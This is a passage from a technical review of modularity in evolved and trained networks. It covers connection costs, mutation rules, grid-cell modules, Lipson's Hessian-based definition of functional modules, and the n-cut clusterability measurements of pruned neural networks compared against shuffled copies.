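The evidence that organisms face such costs is strongest for blood vessels and nervous systems, where length clearly matters. For other networks, Clune and colleagues offer hypotheses, such as that a stretch of DNA has room for only so many regulatory proteins and a protein's surface has room for only so many partners. In a discussion of *Evolution of Modularity*, an online essay about Kashtan and Alon's experiments, one participant accepted connection costs as a likely cause of modules in the human brain but doubted that they could be the main cause in so many different kinds of biological system. This objection seems fair until someone measures the costs inside cells.

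The kind of penalty also matters. In the two-by-two example, a penalty on squared strength favoured the mixed table, which has four weak connections, whereas a penalty on the number of connections would favour the modular table, which has only two. Clune and colleagues obtained similar results whether they penalised the length or the number of connections, but in both cases the way to reduce the penalty was to remove connections.

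### Modules from copying, mutation and growth

Other explanations don't assume that modular networks, or networks that need fewer resources, have any advantage. The simplest starts from gene duplication. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the new protein at first interacts with the same partners as the old one. Later mutations remove some of these interactions and add others. Lorenz and colleagues describe simulations without selection for any function, in which networks that grew only by copying and altering nodes came to resemble the network of protein interactions in yeast, including its modules.

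But this resemblance does not show that real networks grew in the same way. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the genes for most regulatory proteins came from other organisms, not from duplication within the species. Lorenz and colleagues also object that duplication might explain how modules first appear, but not why they last if non-modular networks work better.

Mutation may help to preserve modularity. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares two ways of altering the strength of an interaction. If each mutation adds a random amount, an interaction of strength zero soon drifts away from zero. If each mutation multiplies the strength by a random factor, an interaction near zero stays near zero, and one at exactly zero stays at zero. The second rule, which is more realistic according to the study, led to modular networks when particular inputs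 mattered only for particular outputs, but the first did not. In this explanation, mutation keeps weak links weak, and selection determines which links can be weak without harm.

Clune and colleagues had tried a different bias, making the removal of a connection ten times as likely as the addition of one, but their simulated networks became neither sparse nor modular. A general tendency to lose connections is evidently not enough, at least when selection for performance can keep restoring them.

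Modules can also arise while an individual grows. Grid cells, which help animals navigate, each fire at many places arranged in a triangular grid across the animal's surroundings. The grid spacing increases in steps along one axis of the brain region that contains the cells, and cells with the same spacing form a module. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) gives the average ratio between successive spacings as 1.4 to 1.7.

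Urdapilleta, Si and Treves (2017), in *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells*, showed with a model that modules can form without a genetic instruction to mark each boundary. Each simulated cell would have had a slightly different grid spacing in isolation, but when connected, the cells settled into groups that shared a spacing. In Kang and Balasubramanian's model, each cell inhibits others at a certain distance, which sets its grid spacing. This distance increases smoothly along the axis, and excitatory connections link cells with different inhibition distances along it. The grid spacing again increases in distinct steps.

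In 2025 Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete proposed a general principle of this kind in *Nature*, called peak selection. According to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, it combines a smooth gradient with competition between neighbours to produce sharply separated modules. If the system becomes larger, the modules grow but their number stays the same. Biologists can test the model's prediction that no gene or property of individual cells has to change abruptly at the boundary between grid modules. The same mathematics might explain why species form distinct communities along a mountainside where temperature and rainfall change gradually.

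Peak selection explains how a brain can build modules with few instructions, but not why evolution kept a gradient and connections that have this effect. The modules it produces all do the same kind of job at different scales, unlike those in the retina task.

### Noise in the units

Training a neural network poses the same problem as evolution with a fixed goal, because an ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, looked for a remedy in the behaviour of nerve cells, whose firing varies more when they fire faster.

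They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on a task with four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of one input, so the task consisted of four unrelated problems. During training, they added random noise to every unit's activation $h_i$, with a variance of $\sigma^2|h_i|^\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0$, all units are equally noisy. If $\alpha$ is 1 or 2, more active units are noisier. The noise in one layer adds an average squared error to the input of the next:

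$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{k,i} w_{ki}^2\,|h_i|^\alpha$$

Here $w_{ki}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $k$ in the next layer. To measure modularity, Qian and colleagues grouped the units of each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights, ignoring signs. The units formed four groups, one for each problem, when $\alpha$ was 1 or 2, but not when there was no noise or the same noise everywhere.

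The formula helps to explain the failure at $\alpha = 0$, where the error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose two hidden units pass $x_1$ and $x_2$ to two outputs, each through a weight of 1. The squared weights add up to 2. If the hidden units instead carry the mixtures $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, four weights of about ±0.71 recover the inputs, and their squares also add up to 2. Keeping the signals apart therefore does not reduce the error. In this linear example, the same is true at $\alpha = 2$. Qian and colleagues found that linear networks, whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, stayed mixed at $\alpha = 2$. The units in their main networks pass on positive sums in full but only a tenth of negative ones.

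Since noise also makes training less accurate, they replaced it with a penalty in the loss. For $\alpha = 2$, the penalty is the squared activation of each unit multiplied by the squares of its outgoing weights, summed over the network. This penalty produced the same four groups, as did dropout at a rate of 5%, but the usual penalty on squared weights did not. The dropout result is interesting because dropout is so common, although the test covered only this small task.

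These results depend on the task being separable. In two further tests, Qian and colleagues added a step that combined two of the four streams, either before or after the nonlinear functions. The networks mixed the streams only in the layer where the task required it, which was either the first or the last. The penalty therefore helps a network find a division that exists in the task, whereas the connection cost of Clune and colleagues raised $Q$ somewhat even when the task had no such division.

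Finding the division also takes a lot of data. The network has to learn that the first output does not depend on the second, third or fourth input, which requires examples close together in every direction. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as $D\,m^D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the number of examples needed for a single input. If $m$ were 10, four inputs would need about 40,000 examples and eight would need 800 million. Their experiments also showed exponential growth. They suggest that evolution may have found the useful divisions over a very long time and passed them on as ready-made brain structure, which an individual can use to learn new tasks.

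### When modules help

Several of these mechanisms produce modules whether or not modules are useful, so the existence of modules is poor evidence that they are beneficial. In mathematical models of adaptation, the benefits are mixed. A standard model gives an organism $n$ traits, and its fitness falls smoothly as they move away from their best values. Orr showed that adaptation in this model slows down at least in proportion to $n$. Welch and Waxman restricted each mutation to the traits of one module, expecting this to remove the slowdown, but it did not. Lorenz and colleagues report that such modularity speeds up adaptation if only one trait is far from its best value, because a mutation that changes many traits at once then does harm. Modularity may slow adaptation if all the traits are far from their best values, because such a mutation can then be an advantage.

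Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, revised the case for modularity that he had made with Wagner. He argues that the benefits come from an alignment between the ways an organism can vary and the changes that selection favours. Modules may help bring this about, but they are useless if they divide the organism along the wrong lines. In the retina experiment, the division suited the tasks because both used the same left and right objects. Networks evolved for those tasks might adapt no faster to a task whose objects straddled the middle.

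Qian and colleagues tested the favourable case with networks that were modular from the start. Each of the two inputs passed through its own module before the network combined them. The task was to learn the height of a bell-shaped surface over a disc. That height depends only on the sum $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, so the task suits this layout exactly. The networks trained on two opposite quarters of the disc and then had to predict the other two. A typical modular network did almost as well on the new quarters as on the training quarters, and its two modules had learned to compute squares. Fully connected networks fitted the training quarters but made much larger errors on the rest. But in two or three runs out of 20, the modular network learned a different function, which matched the bell on the training quarters and had a false ridge on the others.

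## 2004 to 2007: Lipson defines a module by where its function is located

Clune and colleagues scored only the connections of their networks, so they had to check separately whether the groups did different jobs. Lipson had earlier tried to define modules by their function. In *On the Origin of Modular Variation*, Lipson, Pollack and Suh (2002) defined a module as a functional unit that is relatively separable from the structure around it. In their simulations, modules arose spontaneously in response to variation, and the degree of separation grew with the logarithm of the rate of variation.

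*Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems* (Lipson, 2004) proposed a measure for "relatively separable", which still lacked one. Lipson presented the paper at a workshop in Seattle, and a journal version followed in 2007.

### Modularity, regularity and hierarchy

Lipson defines functional modularity as "the structural localization of function". A modular part's contribution depends mostly on the part itself rather than on the rest of the system.

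A structure is regular to the extent that its description can be compressed. A fence of 100 identical posts is regular because its plan only has to describe one post and give the number of posts. Regularity is measured as the inverse of the description's length.

Hierarchy is the recursive composition of structure or function, so that parts form larger parts, as in Simon's account. Lipson suggests measuring it by drawing the system as a graph and checking how closely the path lengths between its elements follow a power law. This measure is rough because path lengths alone do not show which parts contain which.

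A car has one engine, one carburetor (which mixes fuel with air) and one transmission. Each is a module, even though none appears twice. A mechanic can, for example, fit a newer type of carburetor without changing the rest of the engine. The car's hood is regular without repeating any module, because a smooth surface takes little information to describe. So neither modularity nor regularity requires the other. People confuse them because engineers like to reuse good modules, which makes a design more regular. For Lipson, a repeated pattern suggests that there may be a module but does not prove it.

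Hornby (2008), in *Improving the Scalability of Generative Representations*, measured the three properties separately and compared five ways of encoding designs for evolution that allowed different combinations of these properties. The encoding that allowed all three produced the best designs.

### From dependence to second derivatives

To measure functional modularity, an analyst first has to define both the function and the structure quantitatively. The function might be an organism's fitness or a machine's quality, expressed as one number $F$, and the structure might be a list of adjustable parameters. The analyst then takes any chunk of the system, meaning some of the parameters, and uses first derivatives to measure how strongly $F$ depends on each of them.

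The last step is to measure how much these dependences change when something outside the chunk changes. The more they change, the less localised the chunk's function is. The rate at which a derivative changes is a second derivative, so the Hessian contains these rates for every pair of parameters. First derivatives alone would show that a parameter matters, but not whether its effect depends on the others. Judging by the passage that Lange and colleagues quote, the 2007 version describes the procedure in almost the same words, but uses the term "modularity" where the workshop paper has "functional modularity".

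As an example, suppose that a machine has two bolts, each with a nut. Let $a$ and $b$ be the sizes of the first bolt and its nut, and $d$ and $c$ the sizes of the second bolt and its nut. Each bolt has to fit its nut. It also helps a little if the nuts are the same size, because one wrench then fits both:

$$F = -(a-b)^2 - (c-d)^2 - 0.1\,(b-c)^2$$

For the chunk {a,b}, the first derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = 2(b-a), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial b} = 2(a-b) + 0.2(c-b)$$

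Whether a thicker bolt would help depends only on its own nut. Whether a larger nut would help depends mainly on its bolt, but also slightly on the other nut. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, with rows and columns in the order $a, b, c, d$:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -2.2 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & -2.2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The numbers on the diagonal measure how a parameter's effect changes with its own value, so they do not matter for the grouping. The others form two blocks with a weak link between them, like the heat flows in Simon's building, except that they measure how the effect of one size on $F$ depends on another size, not what passes between them. Adding up the links for several possible chunks shows why {a,b} is a good choice.

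| Chunk | Links inside | Links to the outside |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | 2 | 0.2 |
| {b,c} | 0.2 | 4 |
| {a,c} | 0 | 4.2 |
| {a,b,c} | 2.2 | 2 |
| All four | 4.2 | 0 |

Minimising links to the outside is not enough, because the whole system has none. Similarly, minimising the edges cut was not enough for Newman. Lipson gives no formula for turning the table into a score, but Newman's modularity score would work here. The grouping {a,b} and {c,d} gives $Q$ = 4/4.2 − 0.5 ≈ 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups.

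The idea of using the Hessian came from work on genetic algorithms. These programs store each candidate solution as a string of values and create new candidates by joining part of one string to part of another. This tends to separate values that work well together if they are far apart in the string, and programmers often do not know which values work well together. Wyatt and Lipson (2003), in *Finding Building Blocks through Eigenstructure Adaptation*, used the Hessian to identify these values, then had the algorithm work with combinations of values that did not interact with other combinations.

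They tested this on a function of 16 variables in which each term mixed four of them. The new algorithm did much better than an ordinary genetic algorithm and needed only 5% more function evaluations. It gained its lead in roughly the first 500 generations, after which both improved at about the same rate. The Hessian therefore gives useful information about which parameters belong together. But the experiment only measured the speed of the search and did not test whether the groups were parts that an engineer would recognise.

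### What modules cost

Reuse makes a system more regular but can make it less modular. If two parts of a system use the same component, the component only has to be described once, but any change to it affects both parts. Programmers have this problem with shared functions, which become harder to change with each new caller. Suppose performance is $f(x,a) + g(x,c)$, where both terms use the component $x$. The Hessian then links $x$ to both $a$ and $c$. If each term had its own copy of $x$, the Hessian would have two separate blocks.

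The other trade-off is between modularity and performance. In an integrated design, information, energy and materials can pass directly between parts, without going through an interface. Lipson compares this to global variables, which any part of a program can read or change, and adds that manufacturers often merge several parts into one piece to improve a product or make it cheaper. These gains are immediate, while the benefits of modularity come later, when the design has to change. Lipson relies on engineers' experience, not measurements, and says only that modularity "often" reduces performance. Some of Clune and colleagues' modular networks solved the retina task perfectly, so modularity doesn't always reduce performance.

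### The problem or the solution

Lipson also asks whether modularity is a property of the system or of the task it performs. Many standard test problems for evolutionary algorithms are themselves modular, so it is not surprising that some algorithms can exploit this. Lipson first suggests that both views may be valid, but in the conclusion describes modularity as a desirable property of the solution, not the problem.

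Lipson therefore recommends test problems that do not reward modularity directly, so that any modules emerge from the search. One is a puzzle with L-shaped tiles that each cover three squares. The area to cover is the function, and the arrangement of tiles is the structure. A 3 × 5 rectangle has the right area for five tiles, but no arrangement fills it. A 4 × 6 rectangle has several solutions. In one, pairs of tiles form 2 × 3 blocks, and four of these blocks fill the rectangle. Others are less regular and less modular, and because they solve the same problem, the difference in modularity must come from the solution.

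But the Hessian cannot measure this difference, because it requires derivatives, and tile positions do not vary continuously. In *On a Quantitative Measure for Modularity Based on Information Theory*, Polani, Dauscher and Uthmann proposed a measure that they hoped would apply to many kinds of problem.

In the bolt example, modularity by this measure depends only on the problem. The second derivatives are the same for all sizes, so a machine whose bolts fit has the same Hessian as one whose bolts don't. Two solutions can differ in modularity by this measure only if the second derivatives vary from point to point.

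The same task can have both modular and non-modular solutions in neural networks, as it did in Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuits. So the fact that a task has separate parts is no evidence that a network trained on it has separate parts too.

### Applying the definition to a trained network

The loss is an obvious choice for a network's function because training minimises it, but other choices can give different modules. In the digit classifier from the first section, each unit passes on positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. Small changes to the weights of a single layer therefore change each of the ten outputs in proportion, and the second derivative of an output with respect to two weights in that layer is zero, except where a unit is just switching on or off. If the function is one of these outputs, every weight in the layer is a module of its own, but the same weights can interact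 if the function is the loss, because the loss is not proportional to the outputs.

Even changing the scale on which performance is measured can change whether two parameters are linked. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of $p = f(a)\,g(c)$. The effect of $a$ on $p$ depends on $c$, so the two parameters are linked. A common loss for classifiers is $-\log p$, which here equals $-\log f(a) - \log g(c)$. The effect of $a$ on this loss doesn't depend on $c$, so the link disappears. Yet both measures rank any two versions of the network the same way, because a higher $p$ always means a lower loss.

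The result also depends on where the analyst takes the derivatives. Wyatt and Lipson illustrate this with the function $\sin(2x_1x_3) + \sin(3x_2x_4)$. When all four variables are zero, the link between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is 2. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both about 0.66, the link is zero, although the function still depends on their product. Links that involve three variables can be missing from the Hessian. If $F = x_1x_2x_3$, every entry of the Hessian is zero at the origin, so three variables that work only in combination look like three separate modules. Wyatt and Lipson suggest using higher derivatives for such cases.

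For a trained network, the natural point is the set of weights at the end of training. The analyst still has to choose the inputs. If two weights strengthen each other's effect on some images and weaken it on others, the average link between them may be close to zero.

### How weak a link must be

The size of a second derivative depends on the units of measurement, so a link of 0.2 is not necessarily weaker than one of 2. In the digit classifier, suppose we multiply a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming weights by ten, and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Every answer stays the same, but the links between its outgoing weights and those of other units become ten times as strong. One remedy is to divide each link by the square root of the product of the two corresponding diagonal entries, ignoring signs. In the example of the bolts, this gives 0.95 inside each pair and 0.09 between the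 nuts, whatever units each size is in.

Weak links may also reflect a network's layout more than what it has learned. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights for a network with eight hidden units and 100 outputs. Before any training, the Hessian had 108 blocks, one for the weights into each hidden or output unit. They proved that, in networks with one hidden layer and random weights, the links between blocks become weaker relative to the links within them as the number of classes grows. With many classes, each unit therefore meets Lipson's definition of a module before training.

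*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that deeper networks have similar blocks and that training tends to make them clearer. In transformers, the type of network behind large language models, most blocks again correspond to single units. Some correspond to attention heads, the components that select which earlier parts of a text to use. An analyst looking for larger, learned modules would therefore have to compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same layout, a null model that Lipson's proposal doesn't include.

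Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, question whether the links between modules need to be weak. An engine is a module, for example, even though a car depends heavily on it. They argue from a variation on Simon's faulty safe, in which each of the ten dials clicks at two positions, only one of which is correct. The thief can no longer settle each dial independently, but the clicks still reduce the number of possible combinations from 100 billion billion to 1,024.

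Watson and Pollack propose counting how many of a part's states could be the best one, depending on the state of the rest of the system. If only one could be, the part is fully independent. If all of them could be, the system does not decompose. If the number is in between, as with the two clicking positions out of 100, the parts are modules that depend on one another.

However, strongly linked modules do not bring all the usual benefits. In one of their examples, each four-bit string consists of two pairs. The strings 0000 and 1111 score 12, 0011 scores 8 and 0111 scores 6. Changing any single bit of 0011 lowers its score, so a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck there. Replacing the whole pair 00 with 11 produces 1111, which scores 12. Modules of this kind therefore help processes that can exchange whole modules, such as sexual reproduction under the right conditions, but not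 those that make one small change at a time.

Watson and Pollack also point out that hierarchy requires some dependence between modules. If the dials of a safe were fully independent, a thief would learn nothing new from an extra click for each correct group of ten. If every module in a system were perfectly localised, there would be nothing for a higher level to organise.

### Which coordinates count

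An engineer could describe the first bolt and nut by their average size and the difference between them, instead of by the sizes $a$ and $b$. The term $-(a-b)^2$ depends only on the difference, so the link inside the pair shrinks from 2 to 0.1. The remaining 0.1 comes from the term that compares the two nuts. Wyatt and Lipson used the fact that, at any given point, some change of coordinates removes every link. The new coordinates are combinations of all the parameters, given by the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Any system can look perfectly modular in such coordinates, so the analyst has to decide what counts as its structure before looking for modules. Researchers faced this question again for neural networks in the 2020s, when they began to look for modules that combine many units.

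The Hessian also becomes very large. For the small digit classifier, which has 54,912 weights, it has about three billion entries. When Lipson returned to the subject with Clune and colleagues, they used the modularity score of the connections instead. Lange and colleagues later used the Hessian again, but they computed it with respect to the activations of units, which needs only a 64 × 64 table for each hidden layer of that classifier.

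## From 2018: Modules as densely connected groups of units

Lipson's definition requires an analyst to choose a measure of performance, a set of inputs and a point at which to take derivatives. Network science, the study of systems as graphs, avoids these choices by defining a module as a cluster of closely connected nodes, regardless of what the nodes do. A researcher needs only the weights of a trained neural network to look for such clusters. The result is a measure of structural modularity, which many authors call clusterability.

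*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) traces the methods for finding densely connected groups to two fields. Computer scientists wanted to divide work among parallel processors while keeping the data exchanged between them to a minimum. They knew how many processors they had, so their algorithms split a graph into a requested number of groups. Sociologists looked for communities without knowing how many there were, or whether there were any. Someone who examines a trained network likewise doesn't know how many modules it has, or whether it has any.

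### Units with the same neighbours

Layered networks do not fit the definition perfectly, because units in the same layer never connect to one another. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017; journal version 2018) therefore groups two units in a layer together if they connect to mostly the same units in the layers before and after.

The researchers trained networks with a penalty that drives unneeded weights towards zero, then counted only weights above a threshold as connections. To test the method, they trained one larger network on the combined data generated by three separate small networks. The method recovered the three parts. It still worked almost perfectly when they added as many as seven bundles of connections between the original networks, but not with eight or more.

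Watanabe and colleagues also asked whether modular networks perform better. In the synthetic data, networks with a higher modularity score $Q$ usually made smaller errors on new examples, with correlations between $Q$ and error as strong as −0.61. The correlation disappeared when the inputs to the three parts depended strongly on one another. It was also close to zero (−0.03) for networks trained on real statistics about Japanese municipalities. A high $Q$ may therefore indicate a well-trained network only if the task has independent parts.

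### The normalized cut

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) handles the problem of layers differently, by letting a group contain units from several layers. It treats the network as a graph in which every input pixel, unit and output is a node. Edges connect units in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight between the two units. The graph leaves out biases, and a strong negative weight counts as much as an equally strong positive one.

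The normalized cut, or n-cut, scores a division of this graph into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges at each node in the group, summed over its nodes. A low n-cut means little weight crosses between groups.

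In the modularity score example, the four units have a similarity of 0.8 within the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} and 0.1 otherwise. Dividing them into these pairs cuts four edges of weight 0.1, and each pair has a total weight of 2, so the n-cut is 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. Dividing them into {1,2,3} and {4} gives 1/3 + 1/1 ≈ 1.33. The n-cut discourages splitting off single units because a unit on its own always adds 1 to the score, since all its edges leave the group.

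Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's weight that leaves it. With 12 groups, for example, an n-cut of 9 means that an average of 75% of a group's weight leaves it.

No known method finds the best division of a large graph quickly, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from a table called the normalized Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1}A$. $A$ is the table of edge weights, $D$ has each node's total weight on its diagonal, and $I$ has ones on its diagonal. In the example, every unit's total is 1, so

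$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 & -0.1 & -0.1 \\ -0.8 & 1 & -0.1 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & -0.1 & 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.1 & -0.1 & -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers, one per unit, that the table only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0, and (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.4. The other two eigenvalues are both 1.8. An eigenvector has a low eigenvalue when it gives closely connected units similar numbers, so the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues contain information about the groups.

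To find $k$ groups, the algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues and uses their entries as coordinates for the units. For two groups, units 1 and 2 are both at (1, 1), and units 3 and 4 are both at (1, −1). A standard method for grouping nearby points then separates the pairs. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups in most of their experiments.

### Comparison with shuffled weights

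The n-cut measures what Filan and colleagues call absolute clusterability. To test whether a network's n-cut depended on how training had arranged its weights, they made 50 copies of each network, randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of each copy, and clustered the copies in the same way. A network has relative clusterability if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies. The chance of its n-cut being lower than all 50 by luck is about 2%.

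The two measures can disagree because the n-cut depends on the sizes of the weights as well as their positions. If a few heavy weights make up most of a layer's total, they may be easy to divide into groups wherever they are. A network can then have a low n-cut that is still higher than those of its shuffled copies. Conversely, if the shuffled copies all have nearly the same n-cut, a network can have a high n-cut that is still slightly lower than all of theirs.

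This null model is also less constrained than Newman's, which keeps the total weight at every node fixed. Shuffling a layer spreads its heavy weights evenly over the units. If training has concentrated those weights on a few units, the comparison reflects the effect of spreading them out as well as the effect of breaking up groups.

### Fully connected networks

In the main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. After ordinary training, the researchers gradually pruned 90% of the weights while training continued. They chose pruning because Clune and colleagues had found that penalizing connections produces modules.

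They also compared three additions to training: dropout, L1 regularization, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularization, which penalises the sum of their squares. The table gives averages over five pruned networks of each kind.

| Training | MNIST: n-cut | MNIST: shuffled | Beat all 50 | Fashion: n-cut | Fashion: shuffled | Beat all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
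| No addition | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 | 9.94 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 | 8.52 | 8.75 | 3 of 5 |

Before pruning, networks with no addition had an average n-cut of 10.02 on MNIST, so pruning lowered it by more than 1. The n-cut of the shuffled copies fell by almost as much, from 10.17 to 9.18, so most of the drop comes from having fewer weights. But the gap between trained and shuffled networks grew from 0.14 to 0.30.

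Dropout tripled that gap to 0.90. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, notes that one might expect dropout to reduce clusterability, because it encourages each unit to rely on many others. Lange and colleagues later found that dropout also sharply raises modularity scores based on what units do.

The two measures disagreed most clearly under L1 regularization. The pruned MNIST networks were hardly more clusterable than untrained ones, yet shuffling their weights lowered the n-cut to 2.72. This is probably because training concentrated the few remaining heavy weights on the same units, while shuffling scattered them and left the network in small, nearly separate pieces. With L2 regularization, small groups of units sometimes became disconnected from the rest, which gave n-cuts near zero. Filan and colleagues discarded these networks and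 trained new ones, so the L2 figures describe a selected sample.

Even the best of these networks are far from modular in an engineer's sense. An n-cut of 8.35 means that, on average, about 70% of a group's connection weight goes to other groups. If all 12 groups had equal total weight, this would correspond to a $Q$ of 0.22, below the 0.3 that Newman associates with a good division. The 2020 version describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

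Filan and colleagues ran two further experiments to examine where the clusterability comes from. In one, they shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning and left the zeros in place. The trained networks were still more clusterable than the shuffled copies, so clusterability depends on the sizes of the surviving weights as well as on which weights survive.

They also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and their n-cuts after pruning were about the same as those of their shuffled copies (9.34 and 9.33). With 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and each of the ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15. Clusterability therefore seems to come from learning and not from the training procedure alone. Since the labels were random, a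 network does not need a task that divides into meaningful parts to become clusterable.

### Tasks that reward separate processing

Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into one image and labelled it in one of two ways. In the "same" version, both halves show the same digit, which is also the label. In the "different" version, the halves are unrelated, and the label is the last digit of their sum. A network can solve the different version by recognising each half separately and combining the results at the end. They built the same pair of tasks from the clothing pictures, using the number of each clothing category in place of the digit.

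| Pruned networks | n-cut | Shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 |
| Digits, different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 |
| Clothing, same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 |
| Clothing, different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 |

The gap is larger for the different version in both cases, but only slightly for clothing, where comparing the n-cuts alone gives the opposite result. The scores also do not measure whether the groups correspond to the left and right halves of the image.

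Results were clearer on another task. A network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to compute 512 polynomials, all sums of the same few terms, such as $x^2y$. The network could compute each term once and reuse it. Pruned networks had an n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled copies. On this task, even networks with L1 regularization had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies.

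A third idea, that separate groups of units handle different types of input, failed its test. If it were true, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets should be more clusterable than a network trained on either one. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count, and the n-cuts for the mixtures fell between those for the two original datasets.

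### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, which records how strongly the filter responds at every position. Filan and colleagues used channels as nodes and set the weight of each edge to the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting the two channels. They left the input and the final fully connected layers out of the graph.

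The earlier pattern did not hold for convolutional networks. In a small network with three convolutional layers, pruning made the MNIST networks less clusterable than their shuffled copies (an n-cut of 10.46 against 10.03). Before pruning, L2 regularization, which had done little for fully connected networks, gave an n-cut of 8.05 against 10.25 for the shuffled copies, but this advantage disappeared after pruning. In VGG, a larger network trained on small colour photographs, the networks were reliably more clusterable than their copies only when the researchers combined dropout with pruning. With pruning alone, VGG networks had an n-cut of 8.13 and their copies 3.60.

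The researchers also examined six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies.

| Network | n-cut | Average of shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
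| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Five of the networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than 99 of its copies. This is strong evidence that the arrangement of the weights is not random, but the differences are small. For ResNet-50, a difference of 1.4% is 60 standard deviations because the shuffled copies hardly vary. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the six, but its designers built it from parallel branches, and its shuffled copies score almost as low.

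### Weaknesses of graph clustering

A network can score high without having anything that people would recognise as modules. Imagine 100 nodes in a ring, each with an edge to its two neighbours. The ring looks the same everywhere, but cutting it into ten arcs of ten nodes leaves 90% of the edges inside groups. The share expected by chance is 10%, so $Q$ is 0.8. Sparse random graphs can also score high, because each node has so few edges that a search can usually find a division that cuts few of them. The comparison with shuffled networks therefore matters more than the score itself.

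A search for the highest $Q$ can also miss small groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that this can happen even when the groups are unmistakable. The reason lies in the chance term. Merging groups $A$ and $B$ changes the score by

$$\Delta Q = 2\left(\frac{w_{AB}}{W} - \frac{K_A K_B}{W^2}\right)$$

where $w_{AB}$ is the edge weight between them, $K_A$ and $K_B$ are their total weights, and $W$ is the total over all nodes. In a large graph, two small groups would share less than one edge by chance, so a single edge between them is enough to make merging worthwhile. If each group has $l$ internal edges and the graph has $E$ edges in all, then $K_A$ and $K_B$ are about $2l$ and $W = 2E$. Merging raises $Q$ when $l$ is below about $\sqrt{E/2}$, the limit that *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) also gives.

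The fully connected networks of Filan and colleagues have about 40,000 weights after pruning. If all of these counted equally, the limit would be about 141 edges. A group of eleven units that all connect to the same eleven units in the next layer has only 121 edges, so a search for the highest $Q$ could merge this group with a neighbouring one. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) adds that a few false edges can be enough to merge two unrelated groups. Small nonzero weights in a neural network might have a similar effect.

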